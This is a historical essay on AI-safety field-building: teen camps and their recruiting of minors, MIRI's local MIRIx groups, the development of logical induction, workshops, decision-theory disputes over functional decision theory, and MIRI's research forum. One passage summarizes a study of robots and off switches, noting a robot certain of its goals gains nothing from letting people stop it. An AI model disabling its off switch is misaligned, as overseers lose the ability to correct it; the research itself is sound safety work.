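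It is also hard to know what the students would have done otherwise. One former student, who wrote *SPARC applications are now live*, was already a frequent reader of LessWrong and might have found AI safety without any camp. If one SPARC student in a hundred became a safety researcher who would otherwise have done something else, each of those researchers would have cost about $300,000 at the 2015 budget. At the critic's estimate of Atlas's costs, the same success rate gives $8 million to $9 million per researcher. SPARC can therefore be worthwhile even if it very rarely changes a student's career, but Atlas needed to do so far more often. Both figures assume that a teenager has time to become a researcher before the work is needed, which the staff who left Atlas to work directly on AI safety evidently doubted.

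### Recruiting minors

Teenagers appeal to organizers because their plans are unsettled, which also makes them easier to pressure. In his case for the book grant, Habryka wrote that programs for minors should respect their autonomy and avoid social pressure they have not yet learned to handle. He relied on the olympiads' experience of protecting minors. Zhang answered that SPARC exposed students to ideas without pushing them toward effective altruism or AI. In the 2023 version of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, the organizers wrote that they did not select students for holding the right values, and that they chose instructors who would help students clarify their own values rather than change them.

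These are good answers about how the programs treated students, but they don't show whether parents knew what the funders hoped for. The 2012 announcement of SPARC on the blog of Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches mathematics to gifted children, was titled "New Free Summer Camp On Math and Rationality". Open Philanthropy published its hopes that students would learn about effective altruism and AI risk, but few parents read a grantmaker's website. Atlas was more open. Its organizers told applicants that their staff were interested in the risks from advanced AI and inspired by effective altruism, and they named Open Philanthropy as their funder. But the page inviting students to apply did not mention that Open Philanthropy had made its grants to enlarge the community of people working on global catastrophic risks. A parent deciding whether a 14-year-old should accept $50,000 would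 have wanted to know that, since a student may find it harder to disagree with people who are paying for college.

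## Local research groups paid for by MIRI, 2014 to 2024

A summer camp for teenagers might take ten years to produce a researcher. MIRI also wanted adults who could already read its papers, most of whom did not live near Berkeley. On 29 May 2014 it announced MIRIx, a program that would pay for them to meet wherever they were (MIRI, 2014).

Mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers could apply to hold a workshop, and MIRI would reimburse the organizers' expenses. A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers and going out to dinner, or several days of work on one problem. Sometimes a MIRI research fellow attended a group's first meeting, in person or by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions. MIRI wrote on the program's web page that it wanted to get more people thinking about AI safety, and to find researchers to invite to its own workshops and people to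 hire. The cost was probably small, since a local group needed little more than a room and food.

### Where groups formed

By the time the program closed, MIRI listed 15 groups. Five were in the United States (Cambridge in Massachusetts, Columbus, Fort Collins, Los Angeles and Seattle) and six in Europe (Cambridge, Oxford, Prague, Stockholm, Zagreb and Zurich). The others were in Vancouver, Tel Aviv, Canberra and the Japanese city of Kagoshima. The list omits earlier groups in Waterloo, Ontario, where people met in 2015, and Irvine, California, where a student group was starting in 2019. Most of the 15 had one contact person, and being on the list did not mean that a group still met.

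Quinn Maurmann ran a weekend workshop in Seattle in August 2014 and spent most of it teaching logic, with tutorials on Gödel's theorems and Löb's theorem and problems to solve in between. The group didn't start on the paper about truth in probabilistic logic from MIRI's November 2012 workshop until Sunday afternoon. Maurmann thought it should be possible to prove a version of Löb's theorem for that logic. A week or two later he worked out why his attempt kept failing and posted an explanation on LessWrong, where it started no discussion.

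Maurmann told this story in an email thread, Evan's *MIRIxVancouver workshop* (2014), in which two people in Vancouver were trying to organize their own workshop. Plenty of people replied. One hoped to discuss "those papers I fake having read", and another said he would come if he could understand the papers. Andrew McKnight, one of the organizers, proposed the last weekend of October, but that did not suit everyone. He eventually announced one afternoon on corrigibility in late November, for about ten people, and said that anyone without the mathematics could come if they knew the non-mathematical writing especially well.

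The Waterloo group was further along. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) described a meeting of four people in February 2015. Sam Eisenstat, who had studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo, chose three papers on logical priors, which are the probabilities a reasoner gives to mathematical statements before it has proved or disproved them. The group spent most of the day on one by Paul Christiano, and one participant noticed a connection with quantum logic. Eisenstat explained why priors closely related to one by Fallenstein are dogmatic, meaning that they rule out some statements that nobody can disprove, and conjectured that Fallenstein's own prior is dogmatic too. He concluded that the members most needed to learn first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, and offered to lecture on it. *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop* (Eisenstat, 2015) proposed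 checking the same priors against eight desirable properties that Soares and Fallenstein had just published.

Some people in the program were already professional researchers. Canberra's contact was Tom Everitt. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studied an agent that is part of the world it acts on and makes a series of choices. Most earlier work had dealt with a single choice. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own action as evidence about the world, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, so petting a kitten is a sign of infection but does not cause it. Evidential decision theory advises against petting the kitten, and causal decision theory does not. The paper found one natural way to extend causal decision theory to a series of choices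 but two ways to extend evidential decision theory, depending on whether the agent treats only its next action or its whole plan as evidence.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University also hosted a MIRIx workshop on MIRI's technical agenda. FHI said the attendees included Christiano, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and Katja Grace of MIRI. Such a workshop could produce ideas, but MIRI hardly needed it to find these people, whom it already knew.

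### From a Los Angeles meetup to logical induction

The group that contributed most to MIRI was in Los Angeles, and it began before MIRIx existed. Scott Garrabrant, who took his doctorate in mathematics at UCLA, described its history in his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In 2013 he was working on logical uncertainty in his own time. His procedure for giving probabilities to unproved statements was to find a set of statements whose probabilities should add up to one, such as a statement and its negation, adjust the probabilities if they did not, and repeat. He conjectured that the probabilities would converge but could not prove it.

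In December 2013 Garrabrant explained the procedure to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski was at the University of Southern California and turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem. He had published his own solution in 2012, and told Garrabrant that the procedure was either wrong or equivalent to it. Garrabrant later agreed, and thought Demski's version was better.

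The two of them started a research group in April 2014. Garrabrant had not contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, "because I was dumb". The organizers called their meetings something like "mini MIRI workshops" until MIRI asked them to stop, because the name implied that MIRI ran them. MIRI suggested "MIRIx" instead, after TEDx, the name for independently organized TED events.

The second meeting took place on 14 June at a University of Southern California research institute, and MIRI paid for the food. The invitation said that newcomers would probably need experience in mathematics but not in AI. The organizers ruled out discussing how to make an approximate Bayesian reasoner fast enough for practical use, because they wanted to follow MIRI's guidelines on avoiding research that could make AI more dangerous.

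Garrabrant and Demski gave up on the procedure after finding that observing one thing could drastically lower the probability of another when it should not. In August they visited MIRI anyway and described the procedure to Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. Soon afterwards Garrabrant gave the Los Angeles group a new problem, the Benford test.

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many collections begin with the digit 1. The powers of 3 provably follow it. Some powers of 3 are so large that nobody will ever compute their first digit, such as a tower of exponents 3^3^3^... with more than seven trillion threes. The statement "this number begins with a 1" is either true or false, but someone who has to answer quickly should give it a probability of about 0.301. An algorithm passes the Benford test if the probabilities it gives to a sequence of such statements approach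 this figure. Writing 0.301 into the program would be cheating, because a reasoner should discover from statements it can check how often statements of that kind are true, and use that frequency when it can find no better pattern.

The group failed to find such an algorithm for about six months. Garrabrant found one in March 2015, though he thought it "really hacky and ugly". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published it as *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016) at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The algorithm searches for a simple class of statements that includes the given one, checks that no easily recognized part of the class has a clearly different frequency of truth, and gives that class's frequency of truth as the statement's probability. It is far too slow to use and does not follow the ordinary rules of probability. Demski's method obeyed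 those rules in the long run but could not learn from patterns. Demski and two UCLA researchers were among the paper's seven authors, which gave the Los Angeles circle a formal publication.

Writing up the algorithm also got Garrabrant a job. He expected it to be a chore, so he asked Muehlhauser for summer work at MIRI, and became a contractor instead. In May 2015 he attended his first MIRI workshop, which set aside time to write posts for MIRI's new research forum. Writing posts became a large part of what kept him motivated. In July, at MIRI's first summer program for prospective researchers, he defined a property he called inductive coherence, as a step toward combining the strengths of the two methods. A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method had this property. In November Garrabrant presented a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test at a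 seminar in Berkeley, and in December he joined MIRI full time.

The solution came to Garrabrant in February 2016 while he was walking to work. He noticed that an algorithm that failed the Benford test and one whose probabilities broke the usual rules in the long run shared a fault that let a gambler make unlimited money by betting against them. He told everyone at the office, and his colleague Jessica Taylor pointed out that they could consider only gamblers whose bets change continuously as the odds change. By the end of the day, he and Taylor had the core of the proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor published *Logical Induction* that September, after six months of tidying the theory. For much of that time they had not decided whether to make it public.

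Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in "this program has a bug" pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day the prices change, and mathematicians prove or disprove more statements. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited money to lose can make unlimited profits from them. Suppose a statement and its negation both cost 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 in total and pay out only $1, because exactly one of them is true. Or suppose the market charges 20 cents for every statement in a long series of which 30% turn out to be true. A trader who buys them all gains 10 cents a share on average. If either mistake went on forever, a trader could make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor has to correct both. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and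 the algorithm in the paper, like the one for the Benford test, is much too slow for practical use.

The paper reached readers outside MIRI's circle. In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it "a major 130-page paper" on a question his commenters had often raised.

MIRIx seems to deserve some of the credit for this. Garrabrant attributes meeting Demski to luck, and they met at a LessWrong meetup that MIRI did not pay for. They would probably have kept talking without the free lunches. But the group gave them other people to work with on the Benford test, and being in touch with MIRI made it easy for Garrabrant to ask for a job. If MIRI had objected to the name "mini MIRI workshops" and done nothing more, he might have stayed in combinatorics.

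In March 2017 MIRI hired Eisenstat, the Waterloo organizer, from Google (MIRI 2017). MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists him, Garrabrant and Demski as MIRI researchers at a November 2017 workshop. Alex Mennen, the contact for Los Angeles, was one of MIRI's participants at another workshop in July 2018. These are only the successes, and nobody seems to have counted the people who attended local meetings and did nothing further. Still, three researchers was a large number for MIRI, which had begun 2014 with one, and the groups cost very little.

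### The advice in the field guide

In 2019 MIRI's researchers wrote the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which describes what they thought made a research group work. It opens with applied decision theory. Dozens or hundreds of similar people are probably reading the same page and will reason in much the same way, so a reader should ask what would be best for all of them to do. Near the end, the guide applies this idea to contact between local groups. Someone who wishes the groups kept in touch but does nothing about it can assume that many others are doing the same.

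The guide compares the alignment problem to an iron cube one meter on a side. About 150 people could lift it, but only about ten can stand around it. MIRI did not want to be the only place where people could work on the problem, or the authority on how to think about it.

The guide advised newcomers against studying first and contributing later, as many plan to do, because there is always more to study and nobody can tell when they have read enough. It suggested that they write down what confuses them, choose the most interesting question, and restate it until it becomes a claim that is definitely true or false. Reading should serve that purpose and take up less than half of a group's meetings, ideally less than a third. A group that arrives at a mathematical result, or even a precise question, should write it up properly.

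The advice to founders was to start with one or two partners and invite three to six more people only if that went well. The larger group would then elect a president, who might have little to do but could settle what to work on. At each meeting, everyone would list questions, split into small groups for 45 minutes, and then come back together to report. To decide how much to spend on snacks, the group would estimate what a 15% improvement in everyone's thinking and mood would be worth.

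They had found that discussions go best when two people do most of the talking. The "transmitter" tries to get an idea across, however vague or wrong. The "receiver" restates it in other words, writes it out formally, and asks questions that distinguish between possible meanings. The receiver should look for fatal flaws only once the idea is clear. Everyone else watches for misunderstandings and speaks less than a tenth of the time. This method suits agent foundations especially well, since much of the work is turning a vague worry into a definition.

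The guide also advises groups not to treat everyone who comes to a meeting as a member, and to let whoever decides on membership refuse people without giving reasons. This protects a small group that works well together, but it fits badly with MIRI's aim of introducing more people to the subject.

The advice to begin with one's own questions also fits poorly with the experience of the early groups. One participant in Seattle called the prepared notes and problems "basically critical", and McKnight agreed when planning for Vancouver. Eisenstat thought his group needed logic first. Garrabrant did work as the guide recommends, but he had graduate training in mathematics, and even so his early procedure turned out to be a worse version of one Demski had already published. The guide partly allows for this by advising readers to return to papers whenever a question requires it. Maurmann's tutorials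 were probably a better start for a group of beginners.

### Decline and closure

Some groups were already struggling when MIRI released the guide. MIRI presented the Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver groups as becoming more active, but the Seattle group was small and "in the process of restarting". In Vancouver, McKnight and Evan Gaensbauer were still looking for people more than four years after their first attempt.

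Nobody has published a study of why groups faded, but the early emails and the guide suggest some reasons. Volunteers ran the groups in their spare time, so one person's busy month could postpone everything. The guide warns that finding a date that suits everyone can become impossible, and it urges university groups to train younger students before the older ones graduate. The program could also lose an organizer when it succeeded in producing a researcher MIRI wanted to hire. Garrabrant went to work for MIRI about twenty months after starting the Los Angeles group, and losing one serious researcher is hard on a group that has only two or three. Groups that produced work could not count on people reading it, as Maurmann found with his post.

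Until at least 2021, MIRI had a link on its home page for people who wanted to run a MIRIx event. In June 2022 it added a note to its research guide, which Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence* reproduces, recommending the field guide as the place to start and saying that MIRI was hiring less. MIRI thus had less use for MIRIx, which was meant partly to find staff.

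MIRI ended MIRIx in 2024. The notice on the program's page thanks past organizers and participants and gives no reason.

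## Workshops with academic philosophers and computer scientists, 2014 to 2019

While volunteers ran MIRIx groups in their own cities, MIRI continued to hold research workshops in Berkeley. From 2015 it also tried harder to interest professional philosophers and computer scientists, inviting them to Berkeley and helping to organize a conference in Cambridge, England.

### Research workshops in Berkeley

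The last long workshop, in May 2014, was for past participants. Nine people worked on decision theory and self-trust, and Yudkowsky then summarized part of their work in a technical report. Three of the nine, Soares, Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, were working for MIRI within a year.

In the summer of 2015 MIRI ran six three-day introductory workshops. Three dealt with decision theory, two with logical uncertainty and one with self-trust. Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and LaVictoire took part in all six, and five to seven outsiders joined them each time. MIRI's published participant lists include 40 outsiders, none of whom came twice that summer. Only five had attended a workshop in 2013. The rest were mostly students and researchers in mathematics, computer science and philosophy, along with some programmers.

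Nine of the 40, including Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Demski, appear again in the lists for 2016 to 2018. According to MIRI (2016), the summer's events, including its new fellows program, led to two job offers, one to Garrabrant. MIRI also helped run a ten-week evening seminar at UC Berkeley that autumn on agents that can prove things about their own behavior.

At the first of the six workshops, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about counterfactuals. Supposing that a program does something it will not do means supposing a falsehood, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a falsehood. Garrabrant hoped that the sensible consequences would have much shorter proofs than the absurd ones. Eisenstat, who was at the same workshop, disproved the conjecture and then a revised version, and MIRI largely gave up on the approach. Ruling out an idea within months was a good result for a three-day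 meeting, but Garrabrant and Eisenstat had both been running MIRIx groups and already knew the subject.

Apart from a long colloquium in 2016, MIRI's workshops stayed small and became shorter.

| Date | Length | Participants | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2014 | nine days | 9 | decision theory, self-trust |
| May to August 2015 | six workshops of three days | 9 to 11 each | decision theory, logical uncertainty, self-trust |
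| April 2016 | three days | 8 | self-reference in theorem-proving software |
| August 2016 to April 2017 | four workshops of two or three days | 8 to 11 each | machine learning and safety |
| November 2016 | three days | 13 | agent foundations, mostly for past participants |
| March 2017 | two days | 11 | agent foundations, for people new to MIRI |
| November 2017 | two days | 10 | agent foundations and Paul Christiano's research |
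| July 2018 | three days | 13 | open problems in AI safety, for interns |

### The 2016 colloquium

From 27 May to 17 June 2016, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI at MIRI's new offices in Berkeley. It ended just before a major machine learning conference. Over 50 people from 25 institutions attended, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), but only about 15 were present on a typical day of talks or workshops. Attendance was free, and people could come for a single talk.

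The four weeks covered, in order, transparency (how far people can understand what an AI system is doing), robustness, how to specify what people want a system to do, and how agents should deal with one another. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, doors opened at ten, the first session began at eleven, and people stayed for lunch and dinner until seven. The 17 talks lasted 20 to 55 minutes and were mostly held from Wednesday to Friday, with the afternoons left free. Mondays and Tuesdays had almost no program. The four workshops, three on weekends and one on the final Friday, drew 14 to 20 people each. They began with short talks, after which the participants listed topics and split into small groups.

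Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the opening lecture. The other speakers included professors from Cornell, Michigan and Oregon State, so the colloquium reached senior academics, whom the 2013 workshops had mostly not reached.

The workshop on specifying preferences caused the most excitement, partly because of a talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley doctoral student, on robots that people can switch off. He treated the problem as a game between a person and a robot that is trying to give the person what they want but is unsure what that is. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The expected value is 2 if the robot acts at once and 0 if it turns itself off. If it waits and lets the person stop it when the action is bad, the expected value is 6, so the robot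 has a reason not to disable its off switch. If the robot is certain that the action is good, waiting gains nothing, and it is worse than acting at once if the person sometimes presses the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell's result therefore depends on the robot remaining uncertain and on people knowing fairly well what is good for them.

The talk closest to MIRI's earlier research was Critch's, on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect over a trivial difference in code. LaVictoire's better idea, which participants improved at the April 2013 workshop, was a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, if there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional statement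 about themselves, so by Löb's theorem, which had blocked self-trust, they can prove that both cooperate, and they do. Critch extended the result to programs that, like any real program, have limited time to search for proofs.

Several attendees, including researchers from Oxford and Canberra, also began building safety tests for the OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments in which programs learn by trial and error. One test concerned whether people can interrupt a program while it is learning. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt led work on the theory behind Hadfield-Menell's talk. In decision theory, participants found new ways to formalize logical counterfactuals and applied MIRI's recent results on logical uncertainty.

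Attendees told MIRI that the event needed more structure. MIRI agreed, and planned to compress the schedule of future events and run them more like its earlier workshops. Two days a week were nearly empty and the group of about 15 people kept changing, so collaborators could easily miss each other.

In August 2016 MIRI held a decision theory workshop for staff and long-time collaborators and a separate one on machine learning, according to MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016). The colloquium thus did little to bring new people into agent foundations. It did more for MIRI's second research program, on systems like those of modern machine learning, which Jessica Taylor presented there. In November 2017 MIRI brought the two sides together for a weekend that included Christiano and Dai. The July 2018 workshop also brought together interns from MIRI and from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible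 AI at Berkeley.

### The Cambridge conference on self-prediction

In May 2015, about twenty philosophers and computer scientists spoke at a conference called Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI. Two Cambridge philosophers, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, organized it with MIRI and the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. MIRI provided most of the money, and registration was free.

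The University of Cambridge's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence Conference* was scheduled over six days, with at most four talks a day, most in slots of about two hours. Ahmed gave a tutorial for newcomers on the first morning. MIRI sent Soares, Fallenstein and LaVictoire, who spoke on counterfactuals, self-trust and programs that reason about proofs. Vladimir Slepnev, who had published Drescher's problem in 2011, also spoke. Most of the other speakers were academic philosophers. MIRI had met a few of them before, such as Kenny Easwaran, who attended its 2013 decision theory workshop.

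The conference concerned agents whose expectations about their own decision affect what they should decide. Philosophers had argued about such agents since the 1970s, and some doubted that people can sensibly assign probabilities to options they are still choosing between. MIRI needed an answer to the same problem because a program may be able to read its own code, though MIRI and the philosophers wanted different things from a solution.

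### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives a numerical version. A traveler in Damascus meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted which city she would be in and fixed his destination accordingly, and his predictions are always right. She values survival at $1,000 and can either stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo.

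Causal decision theory treats Death's destination as fixed, since nothing she does now can change it. Suppose she is 90% sure she will stay. She should then be 90% sure that Death is going to Damascus, so staying is worth $100 (a 10% chance of $1,000) and fleeing is worth $899. But once she decides to flee, she should expect Death in Aleppo. If she is 90% sure of fleeing, staying is worth $900 and fleeing only $99, so whichever choice she expects to make, the other looks better.

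James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan who also spoke at the Cambridge conference, proposed that she should keep adjusting her expectations until neither choice looks better. This happens when she is 50.05% sure of staying, which makes both options worth $499.50. Soares and Levinstein assume that she then chooses at random in her head, with those odds. But Death has foreseen that choice too, so she dies either way, and about half the time she also wastes a dollar.

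Evidential decision theory handles this case easily. She will certainly die whether she stays or flees, but fleeing also costs her a dollar, so she stays.

Soares and Levinstein reach the same answer in a different way, using functional decision theory. The traveler should think of her choice as the output of a procedure. Death can predict her only by working through the same procedure, or something very like it, so she should ask what would happen if the procedure gave a different output, in which case Death's destination would also be different. Functional decision theory generalizes Dai's updateless decision theory, and MIRI favored it as a simpler way to explain what the versions of Dai's theory had in common.

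Ahmed had published a case in 2014 that is more awkward for defenders of causal decision theory, who might accept losing a dollar when death is certain anyway. In this version, fleeing is free, and a merchant offers the traveler a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the result, so she has an even chance of surviving if she lets the coin choose the city. But whatever she believes about Death's destination, at least one of staying and fleeing seems to be worth $500 or more, while using the coin is worth $499, so Joyce's traveler refuses the coin and dies.

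Since some other causal theory might allow her to buy the coin, Soares and Levinstein added a case that they think every standard causal theory gets wrong. The traveler can now also climb Mount Olympus. If Death predicts the climb, he will find her there, but she will talk with the gods after she dies. Dying there is worth $500 overall, and surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death has gone, at least one of Damascus and Aleppo would be better for her than Olympus, so no standard causal theory allows the climb. Yet people who follow such a theory die in one of the cities and get nothing, while those who climb get $500.

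### From a workshop paper to a journal

Benjamin Levinstein was a philosopher at Oxford when he attended the last of MIRI's 2015 summer workshops. He and Soares later wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* and presented it in Seattle in May 2017 at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, an established conference for philosophers who use mathematics.

They also had to show why evidential decision theory was inadequate. Their example is a blackmailer who predicts perfectly and never lies. A homeowner has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. The blackmailer knows whether the rumor is true, and sends her a letter only if either it is false and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it is true and she will not pay. When the letter arrives, paying would be excellent evidence that there are no termites. Under evidential decision theory she should therefore pay,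 because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. But people who pay such letters have termites just as often as people who don't. They get the letter when their houses are sound, and lose $1,000. Under functional decision theory she should not pay, because her decision procedure affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites.

Soares and Levinstein admitted a serious gap in the theory. The traveler's procedure has only one real output, so the theory asks her to reason about a mathematical impossibility when she considers any other. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) compares this to imagining a different answer to which number is largest in the set {1, 2, 3}. Garrabrant had hoped to solve the same problem with short proofs. The theory also needs a measure of how similar two procedures are, to handle a predictor who runs only a rough copy of the traveler's. Soares and Levinstein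 had no full account of either problem, but argued that the right answers in their examples were clear enough without one.

The Journal of Philosophy accepted a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) in November 2019 and published it the following May. MIRI (2019) described the changes as light editing and noted that the journal had once come second in a poll on quality. In the 2017 abstract, both established theories "face fatal counterexamples", but the published abstract omits "fatal". The paper was published three years after the Seattle workshop, and MIRI's thinking had changed in that time. Around December 2018, Demski had decided that treating decisions separately from learning was a mistake.

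A longer paper, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), set out the theory in detail, but a philosophy journal rejected it after at least one round of revisions. One of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had recommended another round of major revisions. He later wrote on his blog, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that the paper made a significant point but was unclear, misdescribed its place in the existing literature and did not argue coherently for its main claims.

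Schwarz also thinks functional decision theory is wrong. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no chance of another demand. The theory can forbid the payment, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the demand has already arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people who refuse do better on the whole. Schwarz replies that this depends on who is being compared. Among people already facing a demand, those who pay do better. He adds that followers of the theory would do worse overall if someone decided to punish them for following it.

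In his most striking example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist, even miserably, so under the theory he should have children, though his decision cannot affect whether he was born.

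Schwarz also raised the problem of impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the traveler reasons like that, she can conclude both that Death would be in Aleppo and that he would not, and the theory gives her no advice. Schwarz suggested that she instead suppose she is the kind of agent who stays, or the kind who flees, since such agents could exist. This seems a sensible repair, at least for simple cases.

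The shorter and longer papers presented the same theory and presumably had different referees, so the journals' decisions do not show that philosophers accepted the theory in one and rejected it in the other. Levinstein's training probably helped, since the shorter paper engages closely with Joyce and other causal theorists. That paper also left out the cases Schwarz found most absurd. Richard Ngo, then at Cambridge, wrote in a 2018 seminar announcement, *Decision Theory for AI safety*, that the theory had appealing properties but remained underspecified, which may have been a common view among sympathetic readers.

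### Decision theory and the future of AI

Computer scientists worked on the parts of agent foundations that they could turn into theorems. Ramana Kumar, a Cambridge computer scientist who attended the Oxford workshop in 2013, worked with Fallenstein on self-trust. They described an infinite chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided that no system can keep passing the same task down the chain forever, and had a computer check the proofs. They published this work in 2015 at a conference on theorem-proving software. Leike, who had also been at the Oxford workshop, worked with Taylor and Fallenstein on an old problem in game theory. A player who learns about an opponent from experience has to start with beliefs that allow for what the opponent will actually do, which is difficult when the opponent is equally complicated and learning in the same way. They solved it with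 "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device, and answer randomly where a fixed answer would produce a paradox. Their paper appeared in 2016 at a leading conference on uncertainty in AI.

Philosophers responded mainly by holding more meetings. Price and Yang Liu, at Cambridge, and Stephan Hartmann, in Munich, started a series called Decision Theory and the Future of AI, which met at Trinity College, Cambridge, in July 2017, in Munich in 2018 and in Canberra in 2019. MIRI was not an organizer. The meetings covered many subjects, including decision-making with limited computing power, the nature of causation, and fairness in machine learning.

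At the first meeting Kumar gave a talk on work he had done with Daniel Kokotajlo. According to the abstract in DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, decision theorists can ask what it is rational to do, or they can ask which decision procedures people should build into AI systems and institutions. Kumar thought that causal and evidential decision theory were clearly bad answers to the second question, even if they were good answers to the first. This distinction explains some of the disagreement with Schwarz, who agreed that an engineer might reasonably care how an agent does over its whole life but doubted that functional decision theory would win even then. It does not explain all of it, because Soares and Levinstein say explicitly that their theory tells an agent how to act.

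Others at the meeting doubted that the puzzles mattered much. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn examined reasons to think that decision theory might have little relevance to AI. R.A. Briggs, a Stanford philosopher, argued that real cases in which the theories disagree are rare, and that redescribing the problem often removes the disagreement. This argument is strong for people, who seldom meet perfect predictors, but somebody can predict a program perfectly by running a copy of it. At the Munich meeting, Johannes Treutlein, a student in Berlin, spoke on how these problems differ between humans and machines.

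The philosophy journal Synthese published a special issue of papers from the meetings and others the organizers had invited through an open call. Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021), in *Editorial to “Decision theory and the future of AI”*, wrote that the aim had been to build a research community across disciplines. They had planned a fourth meeting in Beijing for 2020, but the pandemic prevented it.

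## The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, 2015 to 2018

Before the forum existed, people working on agent foundations wrote to one another between workshops on a private email list that grew out of MIRI's 2010 workshop, or on LessWrong, which was public but where posts on mathematical logic were mixed in with posts on many other subjects. In 2014 MIRI set up a website for unfinished technical work, which became the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF). It opened to outside contributors in March 2015, and the Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018.

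### Why MIRI built a separate site

Benya Fallenstein wrote the software with Elliott Jin and Alice Monday. In *Welcome!*, the site's original welcome post, Fallenstein (2014) credited Vladimir Slepnev with the initial impetus. In 2011, Slepnev had made Drescher's problem public after a year on the private list. Fallenstein wrote that LessWrong had hosted some of the research, but that the subject had never been entirely on topic there. Academics who went to LessWrong to read about decision theory wondered why people there were discussing polyamory, Harry Potter and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them.

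MIRI also had a backlog of results. According to Fallenstein, many were easy enough to write up, but it was hard to explain to outsiders why they mattered, and a standalone report needed pages of background. Researchers could skip that background on a forum whose readers already knew it.

One of the results that Fallenstein promised to post shows the difficulty. Roughly speaking, a decision problem is "fair" if an agent's payoff depends only on what it does and not on how it reached the decision. Every decision theory fails on some fair problem, such as one that pays only agents who do something other than what the theory recommends in that very problem. Mathematical logic has a standard way of making this self-reference precise. Yet for any problem that is provably fair, some version of updateless decision theory succeeds. People on the email list would have seen the point at once, but a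 stranger would first have to learn what updateless decision theory is, and then why anyone wants a definition of fairness. One use for the definition is to exclude cases like the one Schwarz later raised, in which someone punishes people for the theory they follow.

At first the site had no name. Anyone could read it, but only invited people could post. Fallenstein hoped that Yudkowsky and Soares would post occasionally, though both were busy writing papers to introduce the research agenda. MIRI launched the forum publicly on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use. The announcement highlighted eight existing articles by six authors, at least two of whom, Slepnev and Paul Christiano, did not work for MIRI. A few months later, MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) described the forum as a place to publish and discuss partial results with everyone working on these problems.

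### How a newcomer could join

The forum's administrators wanted outsiders to be able to watch a conversation among experts and, if they were good enough, to join it. A non-member could sign in with a Facebook account and post a title and a link, for example to a result on a personal blog. At first only the poster and the forum's members could see the link. Once one member had clicked "Like", members could reply, and a second Like made the link visible to everyone. Comments by non-members also needed two Likes before the public could see them. The administrators would offer membership to people who had posted a few links to good work of their own. Members could write posts and comments directly and Like other people's.

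LaVictoire, whom MIRI hired that March, and his colleagues took the idea of graded privileges from MathOverflow, where research mathematicians answer one another's questions. MathOverflow's founders, David Zureick-Brown and Anton Geraschenko, gave them advice. The team took the use of links from Hacker News, where programmers share and discuss articles. Newcomers to MathOverflow can ask or answer questions in public straight away and earn further privileges automatically through other users' votes, whereas newcomers to IAFF started out invisible and depended on administrators for full membership. This suited a forum whose few expert readers had little time, though it could also discourage newcomers who heard nothing back.

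The forum had problems as soon as it opened. Several productive people in Oxford, including Nick Bostrom, could not sign in because they did not use Facebook. The organizers agreed that a Google login was a high priority but were short of developer time. One new contributor's link became public after two Likes, but the contributor's replies to comments on it stayed hidden, so visitors saw only one side of the conversation. The contributor also thought that hiding newcomers' comments might put people off.

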